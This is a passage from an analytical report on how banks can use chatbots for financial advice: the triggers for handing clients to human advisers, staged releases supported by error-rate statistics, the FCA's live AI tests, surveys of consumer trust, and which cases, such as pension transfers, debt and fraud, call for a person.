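6. **Record.** The bank keeps the conversation, the trigger, the waiting time and the adviser's changes. It also records clients who gave up before anyone answered.

An adviser who reads only the chatbot's summary starts with any errors it contains, which can undo the benefit of bringing in a person. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, the chatbot captured 70% of participants' preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert. For the risk-taking investor it captured only 53%, partly because participants confused financial terms and partly because the model recorded preferences they had not expressed. The bank can reduce the risk of passing on such errors by asking Helen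 to confirm the summary and attaching her own words to it.

In *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, a 2023 report, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described customers caught in "doom loops", in which a chatbot neither solved their problem nor let them reach a person. Some chatbots could not recognise that a customer was disputing a transaction. Newer language models are better at interpreting problems that customers describe in their own words, but not every bank uses them this way. Bank of America's assistant, Erica, still relies on predefined responses.

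Transfers also require enough staff to answer them. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing an AI voice bot, then apologised and reversed them. The bank workers' union said that calls had been rising. The number of staff a bank needs depends heavily on the rules that trigger a transfer. If a chatbot handles 2,000 conversations a day and transfers 5% of them for 20 minutes each, advisers spend a combined 33 hours or so a day on transfers. A broader rule that transfers 15% takes 100 hours. Without the extra staff, the clients in most difficulty wait behind people with simple questions.

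### What each trigger misses

| Trigger | Example | A case it misses | A case it transfers needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The client mentions debt | A debt the client never mentions | A request to explain what an overdraft is |
| Model uncertainty | The model reports that it cannot answer reliably | A confident mistake | Doubt about a minor detail |
| Client distress | The client writes that losses are keeping them awake | A calm client about to make a bad decision | A joke about being broke |
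| Client request | The client asks for an adviser | A client who believes a wrong answer | A client who wants a fact the chatbot already has |

Topic rules are easy to write and test, but it is hard to decide how broad they should be. "Debt" was among the most prominent words in the prompts that Choukhmane and colleagues collected, so a rule triggered by that word alone would transfer many people who needed no help. A narrower rule might transfer only people who had missed payments, but it would leave out Helen if she paid the minimum on her card each month.

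Models often guess instead of reporting uncertainty, so uncertainty can be an unreliable signal for transferring a client to a person, even though it seems more direct than other signals. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, measures this guessing with 6,000 difficult questions across 42 topics. Of the questions a model does not answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, the firm measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

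If a model with a rate of 59% answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, about 12 of the other 30 get a reply that it cannot answer and about 18 get a wrong answer. A trigger based on such replies would send the 12 questions to an adviser, but clients would still receive the 18 wrong answers. The test does not focus on personal finance, so the rate for money questions could be higher or lower. But the models' answers rarely signalled doubt in Saturn's test either.

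A firm could instead put the same question to the model several times and transfer the case to a person if the answers disagree. That would catch some guesses but not consistent advice based on poor information. The models Bakshi and colleagues tested gave nearly the same recommendation when given the same prompt twice, but a different risk answer from the same client would have moved the recommendation by 24 points or more.

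Distress is a reason to transfer a client to a person even when the chatbot's facts are right, because a frightened client may sell everything before taking in the answer. Distress is hard to detect in writing, since people express fear differently and some hide it. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of long conversations about investments, marks an AI adviser down if it pressures or blames a user who expresses distress. This checks how the chatbot replies, but a considerate reply does not replace a transfer when the client needs one.

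A client's request is the clearest trigger for transfer to a person, and the firm can honour it without judging whether the client is right to ask. This trigger works best for clients who already doubt the chatbot, because those who would make an investment decision based on AI advice alone have little reason to ask for a person.

Combining the triggers helps, but less than it might appear. Suppose 100 conversations contain serious errors, and topic rules catch 40% of them, uncertainty 30%, client requests 20% and distress 10%. If the triggers work independently, about 30 of the 100 errors still get through:

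100 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 30

A worried client is also more likely to mention debt and ask for a person, so in practice the triggers would overlap and more errors would get through.

All four triggers depend on what comes up in the conversation, so a firm can improve them by making sure the important facts come up. Before its chatbot suggests any investment, a bank could require it to ask about debts, emergency savings and when the client will need the money. This would make the conversation a little more like a questionnaire and annoy some clients who only wanted a quick answer, but it would also bring up the £6,000 on Helen's card before she invested, whether the chatbot then dealt with it or passed her to an adviser.

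## Releasing automated advice in stages

Before launch, a bank cannot know how many serious errors will get past its chatbot's checks and triggers. A staged release limits how many clients those errors could harm while the bank finds out. The system begins with no influence on clients and gains powers only as evidence about it builds up. Clients may also come to trust a system introduced gradually, but this claim has much weaker support.

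UK rules do not set a particular sequence of stages, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the FCA associates safe use of AI with clearly defined triggers for escalation and with monitoring of live outcomes.

### Five stages

The thresholds in this table are illustrations. A firm would set its own according to how much harm an error could do.

| Stage | What the firm measures | What permits the next step | What triggers a return |
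|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen: the software advises on real cases beside human advisers, and nobody acts on its output | Serious errors, and who was right when the software and the adviser disagreed | 3,000 cases with no serious error | A serious error, after which the firm fixes the cause and restarts the count |
| Staff: advisers see the software's draft and decide what the client receives | Errors corrected, sound advice spoiled, planted errors missed | Advisers catch 90% of planted errors | Advisers catch less than 80% |
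| Small client pilot: a few hundred clients use the system, and an adviser checks each case before money moves | Clients' understanding, requests for a person, and which clients give up | Results at least as good as those of similar clients who have an adviser | Harm to a client, or clearly worse results for one group |
| Approval: the system prepares each action and the client authorises it | Rejected requests, unanswered requests and mistaken approvals | 30,000 actions with no serious error, spread across many clients | Clients approve actions that contradict their own instructions |
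| Standing permission for limited tasks | Breaches of limits, complaints, and how long faults go unnoticed | Another task or a higher limit, after a new run of clean cases | Any breach of a limit, or more errors than the firm's ceiling allows |

The unseen stage can make the software look better than it is. If an adviser asks Helen about debts and records the £6,000 on her card, software that reads the adviser's file will probably recommend paying it off. Once clients use the service alone, no adviser will ask them about debts. To avoid overrating the software, the firm should have Helen complete the automated questionnaire before she meets the adviser, and give the software only those answers.

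Firms need to plant errors in the staff stage because real ones are too rare to measure how well advisers check drafts. If 2% of drafts are wrong, 500 cases contain about ten errors. If advisers caught five of those ten, their long-run detection rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If they caught 50 of 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to 40% to 60%.

In the last stage, Helen might let the software move up to £100 a month from her current account into savings. These transfers are small and easy to undo. The software's success with them would be a poor reason to let it sell her investments, because selling calls for different judgements and can do more damage.

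Someone also has to decide when a system is ready for the next stage, and a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to call a serious error minor. The firm can guard against this by defining what counts as a serious error before it sees any results. The Paypers describes one firm that set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI before deployment, and others that failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. Such a panel could also decide whether a system moves to the next stage.

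### What a clean record proves

Suppose the software handles 300 cases with no serious error. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run of n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the firm cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Clean cases | Highest error rate still possible | Errors among 100,000 clients at that rate |
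|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

After 300 clean cases, the true error rate may be far below 1%, or even zero, but the record is too short to show it. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. A single error among them raises the upper limit to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the firm would then need about 47,000 cases in total, with no further errors, to get back under its target.

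Good systems will often fail such a strict test. Software that makes a serious error once in 20,000 cases is twice as safe as the target, yet has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without one. A test that allows a few errors would fail fewer good systems but take longer.

A bad system can also pass if it gets enough attempts. A system with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of handling 300 cases in a row without an error. If the firm restarts the count after each failure without fixing anything, the chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts is about 40%. Restarting is reasonable only after a real correction, and the firm should keep a record of the failed attempts.

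The calculation assumes that somebody notices every error. If reviewers catch only half of them, the true error rate could still be as high as 2% after 300 apparently error-free cases, and confirming the target rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 60,000 such cases. Betterment's tax service, for example, could have appeared error-free for more than three years.

Cases that share a cause provide less evidence. Suppose 1,000 clients supply 30 cases each, and a fault in one of a client's cases usually affects the other 29. The firm then learns little more from the 30,000 cases than it would from 1,000, and the fault rate could still be about 1 in 330.

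The record also applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Mills counted more than 20 releases of leading AI models between late 2025 and July 2026, and notes that even an unchanged model can become less reliable as products and customers' behaviour change. At 100 cases a day, a firm needs 300 days to collect 30,000, and its supplier may well replace the model before then. The firm can test the new version on its stored cases before clients use it, which should reveal many new faults. However, a good result on old cases is weaker evidence than a good result on new ones.

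Invented clients are a quicker source of cases. Software can advise 30,000 of them overnight, but people would need 2,500 hours to check the answers at five minutes each. Automatic checks take much less time, but they find only the faults that somebody thought to look for.

### Why pilots miss rare events and market falls

A small pilot may not include anyone whose situation would cause an error. If one client in 1,000 has recently lost a partner and needs to rearrange joint accounts, a pilot with 500 randomly chosen clients has a 61% chance of including none of them. The firm can partly solve this by recruiting clients in unusual circumstances.

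Recruiting more clients does not make a pilot more likely to include a market fall, because every client faces the same market. If falls of 30% begin once in ten years on average, a six-month pilot has about a 5% chance of including the start of one, whether it has 500 clients or 50,000.

Clients' behaviour in calm months is a poor guide to how they will behave when markets fall. The French savers acted on their robo-adviser's alerts less than half as often during market falls as at other times, so a pilot that ended before the first fall would have greatly overstated their later willingness to follow advice.

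A firm can replay the prices of 2008 or 2020 to see what its software would buy and sell, but this does not show whether a frightened client would cancel everything. Until the service has been through a real market fall, the firm could keep an extra safeguard, such as having an adviser call the client before the software carries out a request to sell a whole portfolio.

### When to go back, and to what

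A trigger for returning to an earlier stage should respond to real deterioration without halting the service at every error. Suppose a firm has 100,000 clients and accepts one serious error a year per 10,000 clients, or ten a year in all. If it stopped whenever an error occurred, it would stop in 57% of months even with errors at the accepted rate. A trigger of four errors in a month would give a false alarm about once in eight years. If the error rate rose tenfold, this trigger would have a 97% chance of firing within the first month. Any breach of a spending limit calls for an immediate halt, because correctly built software should never exceed the limit.

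Reversing a release also requires staff. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia nearly cut 45 customer service roles before it knew how much work its new voice bot would save. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* reported that the bot triages incoming calls and that the bank put the jobs under review in late July 2025. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reported that the bank said AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, which the union disputed. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reported that calls rose and that managers had to roster overtime.

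The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, where the bank conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The bank scrapped the cuts in August, about a month after announcing them, and let staff choose whether to stay. This was easy because most of the disruption hadn't happened yet, whereas if it had waited a year, many of those people would have had other jobs.

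The case concerns staffing and reveals little about advice, since the bot's task was to sort calls. A rise in calls also doesn't prove that the bot failed, because calls rise for other reasons too. The bank could have tested the bot by sending it a random half of callers for a few months, while keeping its staff, and comparing how much work each half created. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* describes the bank as one of many companies that have dropped plans to automate customer support.

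Some services will grow too large to fall back on staff. If 100,000 clients each have one automated action a month, a ten-minute review of every action would take about 16,700 hours a month, or some 110 full-time employees. Few firms would keep that many in reserve. A more realistic fallback is to return to asking clients to approve each action, and to pause whatever can wait.

Withdrawing a faulty system protects clients from new errors, but its old advice may continue to influence them. Debt advisers told Mills about people who had first asked a general-purpose chatbot, received incorrect information and then needed help returning to a safer course. Misinformation can affect people's decisions even after a correction. A firm that withdraws a faulty system therefore needs a list of everyone the system advised, and should contact them with a specific correction.

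### The FCA's live tests

The FCA (2025) supports AI testing at two stages, with a "Supercharged Sandbox" for firms that are still experimenting and AI Live Testing for those closer to using a system in the market. In the live tests, the FCA and its technical partner Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, work with firms on managing risks and monitoring the system in use.

The first group of seven firms included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and the FCA (2025) planned to start work with them that October. The FCA (2026) then chose eight more, including Barclays and UBS, which began testing in April 2026. The second group's projects include payments by AI agents and targeted support for investments, which are both close to the later stages in the table.

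Testing is due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. It based its October examples of good and poor practice partly on the tests, but has not yet published the test results. The evaluation may offer useful lessons about monitoring but reveal little about rare errors. The programme has only fifteen places and the firms are testing very different systems, so it is unlikely to produce 30,000 comparable cases. The firms also applied to take part, so they are probably more careful than average.

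### What people say they would accept

Even if a system is safe, clients must be willing to use it. Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, which surveyed 5,026 UK adults for Mills's review in April 2026, also asked how much they would let AI do. Each person read about one of five uses, such as managing insurance or investing savings, in three versions, each giving the AI more autonomy than the last. The table gives the percentage who would definitely or probably use each version.

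| What the AI does | All adults | Adults who have used AI | Adults asked about saving and investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends, and the person acts | 36% | 48% | 34% |
| Acts with permission each time | 30% | 40% | 28% |
| Acts within preset goals | 20% | 28% | 20% |

The FCA says the 20% represents 11 million adults, but most of them answered "probably". Only 4% of respondents said they would definitely use AI that acts within preset goals, while 41% said they definitely would not. In a YouGov survey from December 2025, 72% of Britons said they would not trust AI to act for them without approval.

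The survey recorded stated intentions at one moment, so it cannot show whether clients will move through the three rows over time. Mills expects people to delegate in stages, and one member of a focus group said they would let AI do more as they got used to it. People who have used AI are keener on every version, and the totals imply that only about 2% of the others would accept the most autonomous one. But people who like AI are also more likely to have tried it, so familiarity may not be the reason.

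Respondents also picked up to three things that would make them more likely to use AI for their finances. The most popular were clear rules to protect them (32%) and a proven record of accuracy (30%). Only 8% picked a successful trial on a non-financial task. This is mild evidence against using low-stakes practice to win clients over, although a small financial trial might appeal to more people.

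Mills sorts the public into four groups by their confidence in using AI and their awareness of its limitations. People count as less aware if they trust AI to admit what it does not know or to avoid misleading them.

| Group | Share of adults | Confident in using AI | Aware of its limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 19% | Yes | Less |
| Cautious | 31% | Yes | More |
| Over-reliant | 7% | No | Less |
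| Sceptics | 43% | No | More |

If a firm asks for volunteers for a pilot, it will probably attract many optimists and few sceptics. It would then overestimate how many clients will join later, and might never hear sceptics' questions. The firm would learn more about its clients by inviting a random sample and recording who refuses.

Among people who use AI at least monthly, Yonder/FCA found that 51% of those who trusted it uncritically were likely to use the autonomous version, compared with 21% of those who did not. Of the uncritical users, 39% wrongly believed they could complain if a general-purpose chatbot's advice went wrong, compared with 18% of the others. If clients set their own pace, those least likely to spot an error may be the first to give standing permission.

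### Whether gradual experience builds trust

Laboratory experiments by Filiz and by Germann and Merkle offer some evidence that experience makes people more willing to use an algorithm, since participants' willingness grew over repeated rounds. But the algorithm's powers stayed the same in both experiments, and participants got feedback much faster than clients do. The French savers, who received about one alert a year, would have needed about 40 years to complete the 40 rounds in Filiz's experiment.

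The experiment closest to a staged release is the third forecasting study by Dietvorst and colleagues. People who had been able to adjust a model's forecasts were later more willing to use it unchanged. However, the participants were predicting test scores in a single sitting and had no savings at risk.

Studies that followed investors for longer did not move them from one stage of automation to another. Bianchi and Brière tracked real savers for years, but the savers' firm had no automatic service to move them to. In the ten-week exercise by Lambrecht and colleagues, each group kept the same arrangement throughout. On one measure, long-standing Vanguard clients reacted less to market falls, perhaps because nervous clients had already left.

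None of these studies randomly assigned clients to either a gradual introduction or the full service from the first day, so they provide no direct evidence that introducing automated advice in stages builds trust.

A large firm could run that trial fairly easily. If 20% of clients accept standing permission when offered it immediately, about 1,100 clients in each group would give the firm an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% among those who first spent some months approving each action. That is far fewer than the 30,000 cases needed to show that serious errors are rare. The firm should count everyone who starts, including those who leave during the approval stage, or the gradual version will seem more effective than it is.

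### When a smooth start breeds over-reliance

After a long run of good results, clients may stop checking before the record justifies it. Suppose Helen approves one trade a month for 20 months and all of them turn out to be sound. By the same calculation that applies to the firm, she cannot rule out an error rate of 14%. She would need 25 years of such monthly approvals to lower that figure to 1%. If she approved some trades without reading them, she knows even less, because she may have missed a mistake.

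Less checking can cancel out an improvement in the system. For example, if 2% of proposed trades are wrong at first and Helen catches half, 1% get through. If the firm has reduced errors to 1.2% a year later but Helen catches only one in ten, 1.08% get through. The firm's records would show a better system and fewer rejected trades, but Helen would be slightly worse off.

Academics and consumer groups also warned Mills that repeated use could leave people less able to question AI or manage without it. This would make it harder to return to an earlier stage. A client who has let software run her savings for three years may approve whatever it proposes when the firm asks her to make decisions again.

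The experiments on repeated experience do not establish how serious this is. Relying more on an algorithm that keeps doing well is often sensible, and increased use does not show whether people would still notice a bad recommendation. Deliberately showing clients early errors could put them off a good algorithm, as happened in the original experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

A firm could test both possibilities with practice accounts that hold no real money. It would randomly give half the participants 30 sound recommendations, and the other half 27 sound ones and three flawed ones, with each flaw explained afterwards. Everyone would then receive the same new mixture of sound and flawed advice. If the participants who had first seen only sound advice accepted more of the flawed recommendations than the others did, the error-free start would have made them less careful. If those who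 had seen early errors rejected more of the sound recommendations, the errors would have put them off good advice.

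## Which cases call for a person

An automated adviser with a long clean record may still have handled few bereaved clients or pension transfers, so a firm has to decide which cases to send to a person. Sending every case would be expensive, and professional reviewers make some sound advice worse as well as correcting mistakes. Five tests can help the firm choose.

### Five tests

1. How much could the client lose? The answer depends on the client's means as well as the sum. Helen, who has £20,000, could absorb a loss of £2,000, but the same loss could leave someone else behind on the rent.
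2. Can the client undo the act? Helen can sell a fund within days, whereas money sent to a fraudster may be gone in minutes.
3. Are any facts missing or contradictory? Helen's card debt was missing from her questionnaire.
4. Is the client vulnerable? Credit Connect's *Regulator finds gaps in support for vulnerable customers* lists the main causes as health, life events, a limited ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks, and poor financial or digital literacy.
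5. How well has the firm tested the system on similar cases? Suppose it has handled 3,000 cases with no serious error, which puts its overall error rate below about 1 in 1,000. If only 30 of those clients were bereaved, the error rate for bereaved clients could still be almost 10%.

The size of the loss and the chance of undoing it determine what an error costs. Missing facts, vulnerability and thin testing make an error more likely, or make the client less likely to notice it. A firm can put the two together:

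expected harm = chance of an unnoticed error × loss the client cannot recover

If 2% of cases contain an unnoticed error, the expected harm is £10 a case when the client stands to lose £500, and £800 when she stands to lose £40,000.

Vulnerability alone is too broad a reason to involve a person. Legal 500's *Consumer Duty And Vulnerable Customers* (2026) reports that around half of UK adults have at least one characteristic of vulnerability. At that rate, a firm with 100,000 clients would need about 25,000 hours to give each vulnerable client a half-hour call. It makes more sense for vulnerability to lower the threshold on the other tests, so that a recently widowed client gets a call about a smaller sum than Helen would.

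The table applies the tests to typical cases. Its third column is a judgement based on the evidence discussed below, which varies in quality. Experimental evidence comes from studies with random assignment, observational evidence from what people did in real life, and supervisory evidence from a regulator's checks on firms.

| Case | Loss, and whether the client can undo it | When to bring in a person | Evidence on human involvement |
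|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a guaranteed pension | Very large and usually permanent | Before every transfer | Supervisory, and mixed |
| Large retirement withdrawal | Large, and the tax is hard to recover | Before the first large withdrawal | Opinion: clients' preferences |
| Debt advice | Can include the client's home | When the client cannot pay essential bills | Experimental for automated help with repayments; opinion for harm from chatbots |
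| Bereavement or serious illness | Varies with the decision | On request, and before any major decision | Supervisory, and clients' preferences |
| Contradictory questionnaire answers | Small if someone corrects them early | If a follow-up question does not settle the matter | Experimental for an automated question; none for a person |
| Suspected fraud | Can be everything, often permanently | As soon as software has paused the payment | Opinion |
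| Complaint | The ombudsman can often correct a wrong decision | If the client reports serious harm or is vulnerable | Opinion, and one supervisory example |
| Regular saving into a diversified fund | Small at first, and the client can stop | On request | Experimental and observational evidence that automation works |

### Pension transfers and retirement withdrawals

A defined benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life. Someone who transfers out exchanges that income for a pot of money and normally cannot go back. Suppose a pension would pay £8,000 a year from age 65, rising with prices, and its owner accepts £150,000 instead. If the investments only keep pace with prices and she draws the same income, the money runs out before she is 84.

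UK firms can usually send an automated recommendation without a person checking it, but transfers of guaranteed pensions are an exception. The law requires advice before anyone transfers one worth more than £30,000, and FCA rules require a qualified pension transfer specialist to give or check that advice.

Having a person involved has not always protected clients. The FCA sampled the advice that human advisers gave to members of the British Steel pension scheme and judged nearly half of it unsuitable. Many advisers earned their fee only if the client transferred out, an arrangement the FCA has since largely banned. A firm that brings in a person for these cases therefore needs to pay that person the same whatever the client decides.

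The case for a person is less clear for retirement withdrawals, because part of the problem is arithmetic. Suppose a client in England with £20,000 of other income withdraws a £60,000 pension in one year. A quarter is tax-free, but the remaining £45,000 pushes her into the higher tax band and costs her about £2,900 more than spreading the withdrawal over three years. Good software can calculate this instantly, but it is less likely to detect that she wants the money because a new acquaintance has recommended an investment. None of the experiments discussed so far compared withdrawals made with and without a human adviser, so the case for a person here depends on the size of the loss and on how poorly chatbots have done on complicated questions.

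### Debt advice

The best experiment on debt supports automation. In *Robo-Advice for Borrower Repayment Decisions*, Chak, Croxson and colleagues asked UK consumers to make hypothetical loan repayment decisions. Free access to a robo-adviser significantly improved their choices. According to Investment Executive's *Robo advice shines for borrowers*, people with low financial literacy and numeracy benefited in particular, although many participants turned down free advice that would have helped them.

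The participants learned little from the tool. *Improving Household Debt Management with Robo-Advice*, the academic version of the study, found that those who made every choice unaided improved most with practice. Borrowers would therefore probably need the tool each time they made a decision. FinCap, a UK site that collects research on financial capability, also cautions that the decisions did not materially affect participants, and that people may worry less about trusting a tool in a game than in real life.

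Software can use the balances, rates and fees on several loans to calculate which to repay first. Helen's case is even simpler. A program with data on both her savings and her card can recommend that she pay off the card, so she does not need a debt adviser.

A client who cannot cover the rent may need an adviser to find debts they were too ashamed to list, negotiate with creditors, or explain a formal insolvency that will affect their credit for years. The evidence that chatbots do harm here comes from debt advisers, who told Mills about clients arriving with incorrect information. These reports are credible but do not show how often this happens, and advisers never meet the people a chatbot helped. The case for a person is still strong, because the client may lose their home and has no savings to absorb a mistake.

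### Bereavement, illness and other vulnerability

A bereaved client may have to deal with joint accounts, an insurance payout and a lower income within a few weeks. Software can handle much of the paperwork, and may do it faster than a person. Large decisions, such as how to invest the payout, benefit most from a conversation with a person, and many of them can wait.

Some supervisory evidence suggests that firms serve vulnerable clients badly, though it does not isolate the effect of a human adviser. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA criticised firms whose inflexible automated journeys create barriers for these clients. Mills cites an FCA survey in which 45% of people with low financial capability agreed that there were suitable ways to contact a provider when they needed to, compared with 65% of all adults.

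Staff miss vulnerable clients too. According to Legal 500, the FCA found that some payments firms relied too heavily on employees' judgement to identify them, and that others recorded the information poorly or did not share it. A widow who has explained her situation to one department may then have to explain it again to another. In earlier feedback, the FCA cited as good practice an AI tool that searches call recordings for signs of vulnerability, according to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*. It has also warned firms against relying on language models for this without testing them properly.

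Some clients would rather not tell a person about a problem. Credit Connect reports that embarrassment and fear of being treated differently stop many from disclosing one. In the Yonder/FCA survey, 31% of AI users saw it as a benefit of AI that they didn't have to discuss financial difficulties with another person. Yet 59% of all respondents were highly concerned that AI would leave them unable to discuss their needs with a real person. Computer Weekly reports an industry claim that customers, especially younger ones, are more comfortable telling a chatbot about money worries. If so, a firm could let clients disclose a problem to a chatbot, then offer them a person and, with their permission, pass on what they wrote.

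### Contradictory answers

Suppose Helen says she cannot afford to lose any money, then picks the highest level of risk. The test by Bakshi and colleagues suggests that one clarifying question from the software may be enough, without sending her to an adviser. If her reply is as confused as her first answers, an adviser should talk to her before the software chooses a portfolio.

The threshold can depend on how much money is involved. A contradiction about £50 a month can wait until the annual review, but one about a £200,000 inheritance should stop the recommendation.

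### Suspected fraud

Fraud cases need software first and then a person. Software can compare a payment with millions of others and pause it within a second. A person can then ask who suggested the payment and whether anyone told the client to lie to the bank. Asking the client to confirm the payment on a screen achieves little, because she may believe completely in the investment.

Fraudsters also use the telephone, so a human voice alone does not protect the client. Mills expects AI to make scams more persuasive through deepfakes and personalised deception. The bank should therefore invite the client to call back on a number she already has, such as the one on her card.

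When an AI agent makes a payment, there may be no client present to question. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale. The FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all. These expert judgements do not measure how many losses a call prevents.

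### Complaints

A complaint is also a check on the system that gave the advice. If the same software advised Helen and assessed her complaint, it might rely on the same incomplete record and find nothing wrong. A person who can look beyond that record should handle any complaint that alleges unsuitable advice.

Many complaints are simpler, such as one about a late statement, and software could settle them quickly. Mills expects that a client's agent and a firm's agent may eventually resolve some problems between themselves, but only if the systems can pass complex or sensitive cases to people. National Law Review reports the FCA's example of a firm that used AI to refine its replies, which consumers then found clearer. This is mildly encouraging, although a clear reply can still reject a valid complaint.

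### Regular saving

Saving £100 a month into a diversified fund passes most of the tests. The client can stop at any time, and a poor choice costs little at first. If Helen started such a plan while still owing money on her card, the mistake would cost her about £130 in the first year, assuming a 4% return on her investments. She should still hear about it, but a question on the form would be enough.

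Research also supports automation here. In the experiment by Lambrecht and colleagues, automatic investing kept participants from leaving their money in cash, and the French workplace savers earned more after their plans added a robo-adviser. A firm should make a person available to anyone who asks, particularly when markets fall, but it has little reason to require every client to take a call before starting.

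### Which tasks clients want a person for

Clients' own preferences follow a similar pattern. Costa and Henshaw (2022), in *Quantifying the investor’s view on the value of human and robo-advice*, surveyed 1,518 US investors for Vanguard in July 2021. All had at least $100,000 to invest and already used a human adviser, a digital one or both. They rated 42 parts of an adviser's work, including these:

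| Task | Prefer a person | Prefer a digital service |
|---|---|---|
| Building a relationship | 76% | 16% |
| Making the move into retirement comfortable | 60% | 20% |
| Helping the client give accurate answers | 45% | 35% |
| Planning for different markets or life events | 39% | 36% |
| Diversifying investments | 35% | 38% |
| Keeping everything simple and organised | 28% | 42% |

When respondents had to choose between the 42 tasks, support through market falls and life events ranked ninth for delivery by a person, and diversification ranked forty-first. The order was much the same for younger and older investors.

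Vanguard sells both human and digital advice, so it has less reason than most firms to favour either, but it benefits if clients value advice in general. Some of the survey's conclusions also go further than its questions support. Costa and Henshaw write that 88% of clients with only a digital adviser would consider switching to a human. The question asked how willing they were to work with a human in the future, which they could do without leaving the digital service. Only 135 people answered it.

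The Logica Future of Money study, described in Advisorpedia's *Getting Financial Advice in the Age of AI*, found that 52% of Americans preferred to talk to a human for financial advice and 10% would choose an AI tool alone. For retirement planning, 47% wanted a human adviser. The article contrasts this with simple tasks like making a budget, for which 15% preferred AI and 38% rated AI and humans equally. But the other 47% answered differently, so people may want a human for a budget nearly as often as for retirement planning. The article gives no sample size.

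Other surveys also found a preference for human advice, though their sponsors have a commercial interest in that result. Northwestern Mutual, a US company that sells human advice, found that 53% of Americans trusted a human more to develop a tailored financial plan and 15% trusted AI more, according to InvestmentNews. BenefitsPRO (2025) reported that the human lead was smaller for savings tips and budgets. Unbiased, which makes its money by connecting people with advisers, reported in *7 in 10 Brits prefer financial advice from a person* (2025) that 40% would trust only a human adviser to manage their investments, 34% were open to an adviser who used AI, and 6% would rely on AI alone.

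A client's preference for a person or a chatbot does not prove which one the client needs. Vanguard's respondents leaned towards a person for help with giving accurate answers, but an automated question may be enough. A client who is ashamed of her debts may prefer a chatbot and still need someone to negotiate with her landlord. Firms can use surveys to learn where clients will welcome a call and where they will need to explain why they are calling.

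### When the alternative is no advice

The main objection to requiring a person is that most people have no adviser, so their alternative to an automated service may be guesswork. TheCityUK, which represents the UK financial industry, argues that AI could provide low-cost support to first-time investors and people who find traditional advice intimidating.

Suppose a full human review raises the average client's gain from £200 to £300 a year, but its price cuts the number of clients from 500 to 100. The total gain falls from £100,000 to £30,000 a year, and the 400 people who drop out get nothing.

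People also use AI most in the areas where errors can cost most. Mills reports that 45% of people who sought debt advice in the previous year used AI to help, as did 34% of those shopping for investments and 29% for pensions, compared with 8% for vehicle insurance. Only about 100 respondents had sought debt advice, so the true figure for them could easily be ten points higher or lower. Few people seem to check AI's advice with a person. Of those who used AI when shopping for investments, 78% compared its advice with other information, but only 13% spoke to a person at a financial organisation.

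The objection's assumption that AI reaches people who have no adviser is only partly true so far. Bennetts and Ludwig (2025), in *The Desire for AI Advice in Retirement Plans*, surveyed 2,000 US public employees and found that 72% of those keenest on AI also dealt with financial professionals. Some of the people most in need of help may use neither AI nor a professional.

The objection is also stronger in some cases than in others, because the consequences of doing nothing differ. A person with unpaid debts gets deeper into trouble every month, so imperfect automated help could well be better than none. Someone with a guaranteed pension who gets no advice usually keeps the pension, which suits most people. No advice is much safer for such a client than bad advice, so the shortage of advisers is a weak argument for letting software approve a pension transfer.

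### One call before an irreversible step

A firm can protect clients without having a professional review everything. Software could do the analysis, and a professional could call the client once before a step that the client cannot undo. The firm could impose a few days' delay, or suggest a smaller step first, such as withdrawing one year's income instead of the whole pension. For a less serious decision, it could offer a call.

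During the call, a trained employee would ask what prompted the decision, whether the client has debts or other plans for the money, and what would happen if she did nothing. The employee would need the power to pause the transaction, and their bonus could not depend on whether it went ahead.

Such a call can pay for itself even when errors are rare. Suppose it costs £30, catches half of all errors, and delays one sound decision in 100. If each error would lose the client £40,000 and each delay costs £200, the call is worth making when more than about 1 in 625 of these decisions is wrong. The threshold is so low because the client can still go ahead after a mistaken delay. For the £100 monthly saving plan, where a mistake costs £130 in the first year, the same call would be worth making only if nearly half of the plans were wrong. These figures are invented, and a firm would have to measure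 how many errors its own calls caught.

Someone has to pay for the call. A £30 charge to the client would be small compared with a pension, but it would deter people in debt, who may need the call most. Participants in the study by Chak and colleagues were willing to pay more for robo-advice than it saved them in interest and fees, perhaps because it spared them effort. This is weak evidence that people who cannot pay their rent would pay for a call.

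If the firm spreads the cost over all its clients, and 2% of them reach an irreversible step each year, the calls cost each client 60p a year. Clients who never need a call then subsidise those who do, as they already do with the firm's complaints staff. Public guidance is another option. MoneyHelper already provides free pension appointments for people aged 50 and over, funded partly by levies on the financial industry. Its staff have nothing to sell, but they can offer only guidance, not advice.

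People who get advice from a general-purpose chatbot have no firm to call them about it, but they usually need a bank or pension provider to carry out the decision. If that firm calls them before it moves the money, they get the same protection wherever the advice came from.
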